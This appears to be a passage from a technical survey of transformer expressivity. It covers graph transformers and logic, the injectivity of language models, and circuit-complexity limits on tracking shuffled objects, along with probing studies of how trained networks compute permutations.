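|---|---|---|---|
| LPE | 79 | 118 | 159 |
| SPE | 217 | 226 | 228 |

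Switching the message-passing network from LPE to SPE gained 138 pairs. Replacing that network with the best transformer gained 80 pairs under LPE but only 11 under SPE. The transformer may add less under SPE partly because computing SPE already involves running a small graph network once for every vertex. Each network was trained only once, so the gain of 11 could be noise, though the gain of 138 is less likely to be.

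The experiment also shows a gap between what a network can express and what it learns. Müller and Morris prove that LPE and SPE both satisfy their theorems' conditions, yet the same transformer separated 118 pairs with one and 226 with the other. The 3-WL test, which involves no training, separates 270. More expressive tokens did not always help on practical tasks. On 12,000 molecules, switching a pretrained transformer's tokens from vertices and edges to triples raised the error from 0.101 to 0.114 with LPE. Müller and Morris suspect overfitting.

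### Counting with real numbers and with floats

How a graph transformer stores numbers also affects what it can compute. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) characterises graph transformers and GraphGPS networks without encodings, first with exact real numbers and then with floats, the rounded numbers that computers use. It describes each network by a logic whose sentences are true or false of a vertex.

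The logic that matches GraphGPS networks with real numbers can count a vertex's neighbours, as in "at least three neighbours have label p". It can express only that a vertex of some kind exists in the whole graph, not that at least two do. The networks match this logic only on properties that first-order logic can express. They can also compare proportions, which first-order logic cannot express, such as whether at least half of all vertices have label p.

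Attention averages over vertices, which explains this pattern. If one graph consists of two copies of another, each kind of vertex makes up the same share of both graphs, so the attention averages are equal. A GraphGPS network that computes with real numbers therefore cannot distinguish one six-vertex ring from two separate six-vertex rings.

With floats, the logic can now express "at least seven vertices exist", which separates one ring from two, but rounding means the networks can no longer compare proportions in graphs of every size. In a very small float format, adding 0.25 repeatedly reaches 1 and stays there, because 1.25 rounds back down to 1. Sums over a large graph stop growing in the same way, so the network can't compute the proportions. Rounding also makes counting possible. If seven vertices share the attention equally, each gets a weight of 1/7. Multiplying a weight by a suitably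 tiny number gives zero exactly when the weight is at or below a chosen threshold, so the network can check whether there are at least seven vertices by using a threshold of 1/7.

Neither version separates two rings of six from a ring of twelve, because both graphs have twelve vertices and every vertex has two neighbours.

The float result depends on Ahvonen and colleagues' assumption that the network always adds floats in increasing order. The order matters because sums are rounded. In another small format, (−1 + 1) + 4 is 4, but −1 + (1 + 4) is 3, because 5 rounds to 4. If a program adds the vertices' numbers in memory order, two copies of the same graph can get different results, so real software may separate graphs that it should merge. The main theorems also leave out causal masking, the rule in language models that each position may draw only on itself and earlier positions.

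### Why language models keep prompts apart

A language model receives its tokens in order, usually with an encoding of each position, so the multiset argument does not apply. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that such a model almost surely gives different prompts different internal states. Let r(s; θ) be the vector at the last token of prompt s after the final layer, when the weights are θ. After T steps of training, with probability one,

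s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all prompts up to the maximum length. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The vocabulary, the maximum length and the number of training steps are finite.
- The random starting weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training uses gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that near each point it equals a convergent power series. The common activation function GELU qualifies, but ReLU does not, because its graph has a kink.

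The proof considers two prompts and the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights:

1. The distance is a real-analytic function of θ, because the network combines real-analytic parts.
2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, in the way that a curve has no area in the plane.
3. The distance is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, weights that pass only the token and its position through the network keep them apart. If they differ earlier, one can set a head to attend almost entirely to the first difference.
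4. Random starting weights therefore miss the collisions with probability one. This remains true for all pairs together, because there are finitely many.
5. A training step can stretch or fold the space of weights, but almost nowhere does it flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none. The trained weights therefore miss the collisions too.

Collisions are still possible by design. If an engineer gives two words exactly the same embedding, for example, the model cannot tell them apart.

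Nikolaou and colleagues then searched for collisions in trained models. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code through several models and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token vectors. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. They found no collisions among these pairs either, which numbered more than 343 billion per model.

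The theorem treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but with finite precision some collisions are unavoidable. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 2⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of these prompts must share a last-token vector. However, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. The guarantee about training also doesn't cover some common practices, including clipping and low-precision updates.

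The prompt can also be recovered from the hidden states in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small without an error. Their algorithm works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 97.5 per cent of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. Both methods use the states at every position. The theorem implies that the state at the last position alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work.

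The theorem removes the kind of objection to world-model claims that worked in Blocksworld. Two logs that leave the robot vacuum on different squares are different texts, so a language model almost surely gives them different activations. Limits on which inputs a network can distinguish therefore rule out almost nothing for text. A linear probe may still fail to find the square, but not because the network merged the logs. The theorem also strengthens the case for weak probes, because the activations almost surely preserve the whole log, and a powerful probe could work out the square from it.

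### One graph in two orders

A message-passing network automatically treats every description of a graph alike, and a language model has no such guarantee. Consider a square with corners 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its four edges can appear in the prompt in different orders:

| Listing | Edges |
|---|---|
| A | 0-1, 0-3, 1-2, 2-3 |
| B | 2-3, 0-1, 1-2, 0-3 |

Both listings describe the same graph. A message-passing network receives the edges as a set, so its input is identical in both cases. A language model receives two different texts and almost surely gives them different vectors. There are 24 orders for the edges and 16 ways to choose which end of each edge comes first, so this graph has 384 listings. Including the graphs made by swapping the names of the corners, a square has 1,152 listings.

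Changing a single number can affect the graph more than reordering the whole list. If 0-3 in listing A becomes 0-2, the graph changes from a square to a triangle with one extra edge attached. Similarity between texts is therefore a poor guide to similarity between graphs, so a model of the graph has to group listings by something other than textual similarity.

A transformer can have a world model even if it represents A and B with different vectors. In Li and colleagues' definition, the readout g has to return the same graph for both, and it can do so by ignoring whatever part of the activations records the order. A better test is whether the model treats equivalent descriptions alike. A researcher could train a probe on listings in one order and apply it to other orders, or ask the model the same question about both listings and compare the answers. Likewise, the move logs LL and RR leave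 the vacuum in the same position, so the model should allow the same continuations after both.

Whether two descriptions of a graph count as equivalent depends on the question. Reordering the list of edges should never change an answer. Renaming the corners should not affect whether the graph contains a triangle, but it can affect whether corner 0 touches corner 2.

### How language models handle equivalent descriptions

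A model can be good at telling graphs apart and still fail to recognise the same graph when its vertices are renamed. Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026), in *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, asked three older language models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, whether pairs of graphs were isomorphic. Depending on the model, prompt and format, they were right on 91.5 to 100 per cent of the 400 non-isomorphic pairs, but on only 0 to 39.2 per cent of the 400 pairs made up of a graph and a copy with renamed vertices.

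Much of this contrast may come from a tendency to answer "non-isomorphic" regardless of the input. Gemini gave that answer for every pair of different graphs and for at least 99.8 per cent of the renamed copies, so its perfect score on the first set is weak evidence that it can compare graphs. Thushalika and colleagues did not test pairs of identical listings, which would have helped to distinguish this tendency from difficulty recognising renamed copies. They also asked for an answer without intermediate reasoning, although matching two graphs can take many steps.

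Asking the same question about different descriptions of one graph avoids the first problem. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska et al., 2025) did this for 49 graph tasks with 100 graphs each, varying the vertex names, edge order and text format. It tested six models: two small Qwen models, two G1 models, which are versions of them fine-tuned for graph problems, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters.

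The fine-tuned models lost the most accuracy when Herbst and colleagues shuffled the edges. Shuffling also makes the task harder, so this drop doesn't prove that the models lack a representation of the graph. In a sorted list, many of a vertex's edges are next to each other, but in a shuffled list the model has to search the whole list for them. Renaming vertices is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the amount of work, provided the researcher sorts the edges again afterwards.

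One task was to pair up vertices from two groups. In the training data, the first group always had the numbers 1 to x and the second group had the rest. The fine-tuned models became less accurate when renaming the vertices broke this pattern, which suggests that they had relied on the numbers instead of working out the groups from the edges. On numerical tasks, however, fine-tuning generally made the answers vary less under renaming. Herbst and colleagues attribute this mainly to better accuracy, since a model that is usually right will usually give the same answer.

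The largest model was the most consistent, averaging 88 per cent in three of the four text formats and doing worse only in the fourth, which imitates code for a graph-learning library. But gpt-oss models write out reasoning before they answer, so this one could have put the edges into a convenient order while reasoning. Its consistent answers therefore do not show that its activations already represented the graph in the same way when it finished reading the list.

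## Shuffled objects: what a transformer of fixed depth cannot track

In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of three cups and repeatedly swaps pairs of cups. A language model that reads a list of the swaps almost surely gives different lists different activations, so the activations contain enough information to find the ball. The model still has to compute the ball's position from the list. A fixed number of layers can do this for lists of any length when there are three cups, but almost certainly not when there are five.

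State tracking means computing the state a system reaches after a sequence of actions. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, treat it as multiplication. Each action belongs to a finite set, multiplying two actions means doing one and then the other, and the product of the whole sequence gives the final state. A light switch needs two actions, "leave it" and "flip it", and the product is the parity of the flips. For cups, the actions are permutations, the ways of rearranging the cups. Three cups have 6 permutations and five have 120, and mathematicians call these sets, with their multiplication, S3 and S5. The same structure appears when people in a story trade coins, when a program swaps entries in a list and, in one notation, when chess pieces move.

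### AC0, TC0 and NC1

The limit comes from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that solve them. A circuit consists of gates connected by wires, with no loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one per length n. Each complexity class limits how size and depth may grow with n.

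| Class | Gates | Depth | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | constant | polynomial in n |
| TC0 | the same, plus threshold gates ("at least k inputs are 1") | constant | polynomial in n |
| NC1 | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | of order log n | polynomial in n |

Gates at the same depth can all work at once, so in a constant-depth family, a longer input takes more gates but no more time.

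Threshold gates let a circuit of fixed depth compute parity, which here means whether the number of flips in a list is odd. Complexity theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits, which lack threshold gates, cannot do this. For each k, one threshold gate can check whether at least k tokens in the list are flips. The number of flips is odd exactly when, for some odd k, there are at least k flips but not at least k + 1. A row of threshold gates followed by NOT, AND and OR gates can check this with the same depth at every length.

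NC1 contains TC0, because a circuit of two-input gates with O(log n) depth can count the 1s that enter a threshold gate. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is strictly larger, but nobody has proved it.

### Simulating a transformer layer by layer

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, if the transformer stores each number in c · log n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, but Merrill and colleagues explain that assuming fixed precision makes the theoretical model too weak. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens must give each one a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero in a fixed number of bits when n is large enough.

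Most of the proof relies on lookup tables. A function of c · log₂ n bits has nᶜ possible inputs, so a polynomial-size circuit can store all its values, using one AND gate per row to match the input and one OR gate per bit of the answer. For an input of 1,024 tokens, log₂ n is 10, and a table for multiplying two ten-bit numbers has n² = 2²⁰ rows, or about a million.

The circuit simulates one layer as follows:

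1. Each position has a vector with a fixed number of coordinates, so the whole vector takes up only a multiple of log n bits.
2. For every pair of positions, tables turn the two vectors into an attention score and then into its exponential. The circuit does this for all n² pairs at once.
3. For each position, the circuit adds up to n exponentials. A table for this sum would be far too large, because the input has n numbers. Threshold gates can count the ones in each binary column instead, and a constant number of further levels combines the counts.
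4. Tables divide each exponential by the total and multiply the resulting weights by the information from each position. Threshold gates add the products.
5. The remaining operations, including the MLP, use one position's vector at a time, so tables are enough.

Every step of the computation has constant depth. If one layer took 50 levels of gates, a 40-layer transformer would take 2,000, whether the list contained ten swaps or ten million. The number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the list, so the whole computation is in TC0.

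David Chiang extended the result in 2025 to numbers with polynomially many bits. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer also stays in TC0 if its width grows polynomially with input length, provided that a program with very little memory can generate the weights.

### Three cups need only counting

If the three places are numbered 0, 1 and 2, each swap moves a ball at place x to place a − x, where a depends on the swap. The arithmetic is modulo 3, so −1 means 2 and −2 means 1.

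| Places swapped | a |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 |

A ball that starts at x is at a₁ − x after one swap, at a₂ − a₁ + x after two, and after n swaps at

aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + aₙ₋₂ − … ± x (mod 3).

Suppose the ball starts at place 0 and the swaps are 0-1, 1-2, 0-2 and 0-1. Following the ball directly gives 0 → 1 → 2 → 0 → 1. The formula gives the same final place, since 1 − 2 + 0 − 1 + 0 = −2, which is 1 modulo 3.

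The order of the swaps matters only through the alternating signs. A TC0 circuit can therefore count how often each swap occurs at odd and at even positions in the list, then combine the counts modulo 3. A similar circuit can track the robot vacuum from its log. The vacuum's heading depends on the number of L's minus the number of R's, modulo 4. Once the circuit has the heading at each F, it can find the vacuum's displacement by counting the F's in each direction. The TC0 bound therefore doesn't rule out a fixed-depth transformer that tracks the vacuum for logs of any length.

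The hard part for such a transformer is finding the remainder when a count is divided by m. Merrill and Sabharwal show how to do this in seven layers with an idealised transformer whose heads split their attention equally among the positions with the highest score. Each position first finds the remainder when its own number is divided by m, using the nearest multiple of m at or before it. A position with the count c then attends to position c and copies the remainder stored there. With counts and remainders available, a fixed number of layers can track three cups through a list of any length.

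### Why five objects are different

The formula for three cups works because S3 breaks down into two parts, a flip and a rotation, and order doesn't matter within either part. A group is a set of reversible actions that one can combine, and mathematicians call it solvable if it breaks down completely into such parts. The group for four objects is also solvable, but S5, the group for five, is not. Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking the product in any finite non-solvable group is NC1-complete, which means that the problem is in NC1 and that a very simple translation turns every other NC1 problem into it. A TC0 circuit family that tracked five objects could therefore solve every problem in NC1.

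Barrington's proof translates a circuit into a list of permutations. Each gate becomes a stretch of the list that moves all five objects around a cycle if the gate's value is 1 and leaves them in place if it is 0. Suppose the stretch for gate P performs the cycle α, which moves 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1, and the stretch for gate Q performs β, which moves 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1. The stretch for "P AND Q" performs P's stretch, then Q's, then undoes P's, then undoes Q's. If P is 0, only β and its reversal remain, and they cancel. The same happens to α if Q is 0. If both are 1, the objects move as follows:

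| Starting place | After α | After β | After undoing α | After undoing β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The result, 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1, is again a cycle through all five places, so the next gate can use it in the same way. For a NOT gate, adding the reverse of the cycle to the end of the stretch makes the objects move exactly when they would otherwise have stayed in place. AND and NOT together can express OR.

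Each level of AND gates makes the list about four times as long. A circuit of depth c · log₂ n therefore becomes a list of roughly 4^(c · log₂ n) = n²ᶜ permutations, which is still polynomial in n.

The method fails with three cups. Doing two permutations of three cups and then undoing them in the same order always gives a rotation or no change. At the next level of gates, both permutations are rotations. Rotations have the same combined effect in either order, so doing and then undoing them always leaves the cups unchanged, and the signal disappears at this second level. With four objects, it disappears at the third.

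Lists of swaps are as hard to track as lists of permutations, because any permutation of five objects takes at most four swaps. The problem remains NC1-complete even if the task is only to decide whether the first object returns to the first position, a version that Merrill and colleagues use. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can correctly track even one of five objects through every list of swaps.

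### Whether the conjecture still stands

This conclusion depends on an unproved conjecture, and such conjectures can fail. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some c > 0, where n is the number of variables. The new algorithm is faster than that for every such c. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, explains that many other hardness results rested on this hypothesis.

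Neither the refutation nor the proof of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic released in November decides whether TC0 equals NC1. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and concerns circuits that add and multiply. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't imply the corresponding separation for ordinary circuits or provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

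Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by 7 October, and none of its headings concerns TC0 and NC1. Aaronson (2026) observed that the release also left open whether NEXP, a far larger class than NC1, has polynomial-size circuits. The conjecture therefore appears to remain open as of early December 2026.

Proving that TC0 ≠ NC1 may require only a sharper version of a known result. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks showed in the 1990s that threshold circuits of depth d need roughly n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) wires to compute parity, with c about 2.41. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that if a bound of this form held for an NC1-complete problem for every c greater than 1, then TC0 ≠ NC1.

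### What a linear probe cannot read

Suppose a researcher claims that the activations after some layer encode the arrangement of five objects, and that a linear probe can read it. The layers up to that point form a transformer of fixed depth, so a TC0 circuit can compute the activations. The probe compares weighted sums of the activations, and threshold gates can compute these sums in constant depth even if the probe uses all n tokens rather than only the last. The network and the probe together are therefore a TC0 computation.

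In Li and colleagues' notation, g ∘ f₁ is in TC0. If the conjecture holds, the correct arrangement of the objects is not a TC0 function of the list, so for every layer and every setting of the weights, the readout must be wrong for some lists.

The same argument covers many nonlinear probes. An MLP with a fixed number of layers is also a TC0 computation, so adding one or two hidden layers to a probe doesn't avoid the limit. Training a separate probe for each length doesn't help either, assuming the usual form of the conjecture, which allows the circuits for different lengths to be unrelated.

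A recurrent network can avoid the limit because it updates its state once for every token, so it takes more steps on longer lists. Merrill and colleagues confirmed in experiments that such networks can track five objects with a single layer. But this also means that a recurrent probe could do the tracking itself from the raw list of swaps.

This bound, like others that cover all lengths, does not rule out a perfect score on lists of up to 20 swaps, or even 20,000.

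Average accuracy is a more complicated matter, because the derivation rules out only perfect accuracy. If each action is one of the 120 permutations, chosen uniformly at random, a trick familiar from cryptography extends the limit to averages. Suppose a network and probe were right on 60 per cent of such lists at every length. They could then help to solve any particular list g₁, g₂, …, gₙ:

1. Choose random permutations r₁, …, rₙ.
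2. Replace g₁ with "do g₁, then r₁", and every later gᵢ with "undo rᵢ₋₁, do gᵢ, then do rᵢ".
3. Run the network and probe on the new list, and undo rₙ in the answer.
4. Repeat with new random permutations and take the most common answer.

Each new action is uniformly random, so the network and probe have a 60 per cent chance of being right on the new list, however unusual the original was. In the new list, each rᵢ except the last cancels with its own reversal. With enough repetitions, the probability that the majority answer is correct gets as close to 1 as one likes. Threshold gates can take the majority, so this procedure would put five-object tracking in TC0. If the conjecture holds for unrelated circuits, 60 per cent accuracy at every length is therefore as impossible as perfect accuracy.

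This trick works only with uniformly random permutations, so it doesn't apply to stories in which people rarely trade anything. A probe might be right about nearly all such stories without contradicting the theorem.

### Combining swaps in pairs

The limit applies when the number of layers stays fixed as the list of swaps grows. If the number of layers can grow, slow growth is enough, because the network doesn't have to process the swaps one at a time. Multiplication of permutations is associative, so the network can combine adjacent swaps first and then combine the results.

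Suppose a list of 64 swaps of five objects begins with 1-3, 3-5, 2-4 and 1-5, where the numbers are places. The first two swaps combine into the cycle 1 → 5 → 3 → 1. The next two exchange places 2 and 4 and places 1 and 5. Combining these two results gives a permutation that leaves the object at place 1 where it is, exchanges the objects at 3 and 5, and exchanges those at 2 and 4. Following the objects through the four swaps one at a time gives the same result.

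Meanwhile, the network does the same for the rest of the list. The 64 swaps become 32 summaries, then 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so six stages replace 64 sequential steps. In each stage, attention can bring two summaries together, and an MLP can combine them using a lookup table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries.

A transformer can also compute the arrangement after every swap in the same six stages. In the first stage, each position combines its own swap with the one before it into a summary. In the next five stages, it combines its summary with the one 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 positions earlier. If there is no position that far back, it keeps what it has. After six stages, each position's summary covers every swap up to and including its own.

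*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2023) introduced this construction for transformers. An automaton is a system with finitely many states in which each action determines the next state. The paper's shortcuts are exact computations that take fewer sequential steps than there are actions, unlike the shortcuts about walls that a network might learn from the vacuum's log. Merrill and Sabharwal explain that the construction needs different weights for each input length, omits the additions that carry earlier vectors forward, and assumes unusual position encodings.

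Merrill and Sabharwal give two constructions that remove the last two restrictions. The first uses 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for lists of up to n actions, where the brackets mean rounding up. That makes 29 layers for 64 swaps, and 80 layers are enough for 262,144.

The second construction uses the same weights at every length. It repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then applies nine final layers, so 64 swaps take 57 layers. This is consistent with the TC0 bound because the number of repetitions grows with the length of the list.

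Both constructions apply to every automaton whose number of states stays fixed as the list grows. If the number of objects also grew, combining two summaries would become harder, and it is unclear whether logarithmic depth would still be enough.

A network can also use fewer layers by combining more than two summaries at once. Groups of four reduce 64 swaps to 16 summaries, then 4, then 1, which takes three stages instead of six. But the table for one combination grows from 14,400 entries to 120⁴, or about 207 million. The conjecture implies that the depth must grow without limit, but not that it must grow as fast as log n.

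### How depth and width affect trained transformers

Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether trained transformers need depth of this kind. They used A5, the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. It is the smallest non-solvable group, so tracking it is also NC1-complete. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations, with the correct running product as the label at every token. For each model, they recorded the last position at which it was at least 95 per cent accurate and kept the best result from several training runs.

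One series had 6 to 24 layers, all with a width of 512. The fitted line was

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8,

where d is the number of layers and n is the length the model could handle. The fit explained 93 per cent of the variance. Each doubling of the length took about five more layers, compared with four in the first construction and eight in the second.

| Length | Layers in the first construction | Layers from the fitted line |
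|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25 | 8.2 |
| 64 | 29 | 13.0 |
| 128 | 33 | 17.8 |
| 256 | 37 | 22.6 |

Extra width helped much less. In another series, with six layers and widths from 128 to 1,024, the fitted line was n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7, where w is the width. Doubling the width therefore let the model handle only about seven more permutations. By this line, a six-layer model would need a width of about 26,000 to handle 64 permutations, while a model of width 512 would need about 13 layers. The 26,000 figure is extrapolated far beyond the tested widths, and the line was fitted to only four widths.

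These measurements do not depend on whether TC0 equals NC1. They reflect learnability as well as expressivity, and they do not test length generalization, since the training sequences were as long as the test sequences.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the trained models learned a construction that needs about as much depth as the theoretical one. The slope is evidence of how much depth the models need, but it doesn't show that they combine permutations in pairs. A network that combined larger groups in some stages, or used several layers for each combination, could produce a similar slope. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to probe for summaries of particular stretches of the list and intervene to change them.

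## What transformers trained on shuffles compute

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside trained networks to find out whether they combine permutations in pairs or use another method.

Each input token was a permutation of three or five objects, and after every token the network had to output the current arrangement. Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each number of objects, trained on 90 per cent of them and kept the rest for analysis. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on general text. Others used GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes, some with random starting weights.

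### Restoring part of a run

At each layer, one linear probe predicted the current arrangement and another predicted its parity, meaning whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce.

The second test was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. It uses two lists that differ only in their first permutation and lead to different final arrangements. The researcher runs the network on the second, "corrupted" list, but at one layer overwrites the activations at the first p positions with those from the first, "clean" list. If the answer changes to the clean one, the information about the first permutation was still within those p positions. If nothing changes, it had already moved further along the list. The score compares log probabilities:

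LD = log P(clean answer) − log P(corrupted answer)

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 1 means patching fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means it had no effect. Repeating the test for every layer and every p shows how the information travels towards the last token.

### Four candidate algorithms

Li, Guo and Andreas worked out what both tests would show for four algorithms.

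The sequential algorithm applies one permutation per layer. The parallel algorithm finds all the arrangements within a fixed number of layers, as the counting method for three cups does. The associative algorithm combines permutations in pairs, so after l layers each position holds the combined effect of the last 2ˡ permutations.

For these three, the same number describes both predictions. It is the number of positions, counted from the start, where a probe can read the arrangement, and also the number that one must restore to change the final answer. For a list of 64 permutations, the idealised algorithms give:

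| After layer | Sequential | Parallel, if it takes three layers | Associative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 64 |

The parity-associative algorithm computes the parity of every arrangement in a few early layers and works out the rest by combining pairs. A parity probe should therefore reach full accuracy early, while the probe for the arrangement improves exponentially. Patching results should depend on whether the two lists' final arrangements have the same parity. If they do, the pattern looks associative. If they don't, the last position already holds the corrupted list's parity after the early layers, so restoring a prefix then gives an answer that is right except for its parity.

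### Four swaps, worked out in two ways

Suppose a red, a green and a blue cup stand at places 0, 1 and 2, and someone makes the swaps 0-1, 1-2, 0-2 and 0-1. Following the swaps one at a time gives RGB → GRB → GBR → RBG → BRG.

In the associative algorithm, the network combines the first two swaps and, in parallel, the last two. Each pair moves every cup one place to the left, with the cup at place 0 going round to place 2. Together the two pairs move every cup two places to the left, which gives BRG.

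The parity-associative algorithm first checks whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Here there are four swaps, and only RGB, GBR and BRG take an even number, so the network can rule out the other three arrangements before it locates any cup. The red cup's position is then enough to choose among the remaining three. The first pair of swaps moves the red cup from place 0 to place 2, and the second pair moves it from place 2 to place 1. The final arrangement must be BRG, the only one of the three with red at place 1.

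The lists in the experiment also contained permutations other than swaps, so to find the parity a network had to count the odd permutations instead of all the tokens. With five objects, knowing the parity narrows the possible arrangements from 120 to 60.

### Two mechanisms in the trained networks

The networks fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. Both groups appeared with three objects and with five. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of the sequential or the parallel algorithm. Probing and patching gave the same classification for every network.

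In the parity-associative networks trained on three objects, a probe at around the second layer gave the correct arrangement a probability of about one third, as expected if the network had computed only the parity by that point. In the associative networks, a linear probe could read parity only at the final layer or not at all.

Li, Guo and Andreas found further evidence in the attention heads, scoring each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. With three objects, the top three heads in a parity-associative network scored 90, 86 and 67 per cent, while no head in an associative network exceeded 4 per cent. With five objects, the top score was 84 per cent in a parity-associative network and 6 per cent in an associative one. Attention in the associative networks formed a rough tree, with later layers drawing on positions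 further apart.

Both kinds of network were accurate up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly. Li, Guo and Andreas recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98 per cent. This length was the same for parity and the full arrangement in associative networks, but it was longer for parity in parity-associative networks.

The associative models generally handled longer lists better than the parity-associative ones. In one experiment, two associative and three parity-associative GPT-2 models were trained on gradually longer lists. All five learned lists of 25 permutations, but only the two associative models generalised when the length rose to 50.

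### What decides which mechanism a network learns

Two networks with the same design and starting weights could learn different algorithms just because they received the training data in a different order. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity-associative one, whether pretrained or not. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity-associative one if trained from scratch. Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned.

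Li, Guo and Andreas could also steer which algorithm a network learned by training it on another task first. Networks first trained to predict parity learned the parity-associative algorithm, even when they were pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Networks first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents, where each topic favoured certain permutations, always learned the associative algorithm. Training first on random sequences had no effect. For these comparisons, the researchers classified the networks by how they generalised after 10,000 training steps, not by the full set of probes and patches.

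During training, parity-associative networks learn parity over all 100 positions before they learn the arrangements. Associative networks improve on both together, and tend to train faster and reach a lower final loss.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible reason why transformers can learn parity first. Group theory splits the task of combining permutations into independent components of different dimensions. The paper proves that a simplified two-layer network learns these components one at a time, and favors low-dimensional ones more strongly as the list gets longer. Parity is a one-dimensional component, so such a network would tend to learn it early. But the proof does not cover transformers, and it does not explain why some of them learn parity and arrangement together.

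### What theory had already excluded

Theory ruled out the sequential algorithm before anyone trained a probe. Information can move from one position to another only once per layer, so a 12-layer network that adds one permutation per layer can combine at most 13 permutations and cannot track a sequence of 100.

This argument depends on counting layers, not on the TC0 bound. The bound does not rule out a parallel method for lists of 100 permutations, so the evidence against the parallel algorithm came from the experiments.

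The associative algorithm was also a hypothesis drawn from theory. Repeatedly combining pairs reduces 100 permutations to one in seven stages, which fit into 12 layers. But the parity-associative algorithm fits too, so researchers could not choose between them from theory alone. Li, Guo and Andreas knew of no earlier proposal to track permutations with the parity-associative algorithm.

They describe the layer-by-layer patterns as "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence for an algorithm. Combining three or more shuffles at a time, for example, would also give exponential growth. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on A5, the 60 even permutations of five objects. Networks with two, four and eight layers tracked the arrangement up to about positions 8, 30 and 110, respectively. Combining shuffles in pairs at each layer would reach only position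 4 with two layers and position 16 with four, which suggests that some networks combine more than two at a time.

In the associative algorithm, most positions in the middle layers hold the combined effect of a recent stretch of permutations, not the current arrangement. A probe for the arrangement would therefore fail at these positions even if the network's final answer is right.

A successful probe in the last layers is less informative here than in a network that predicts moves, because these networks had to output the arrangement after every token. Their world model is therefore not emergent in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) also notes that the training target included the intermediate states.

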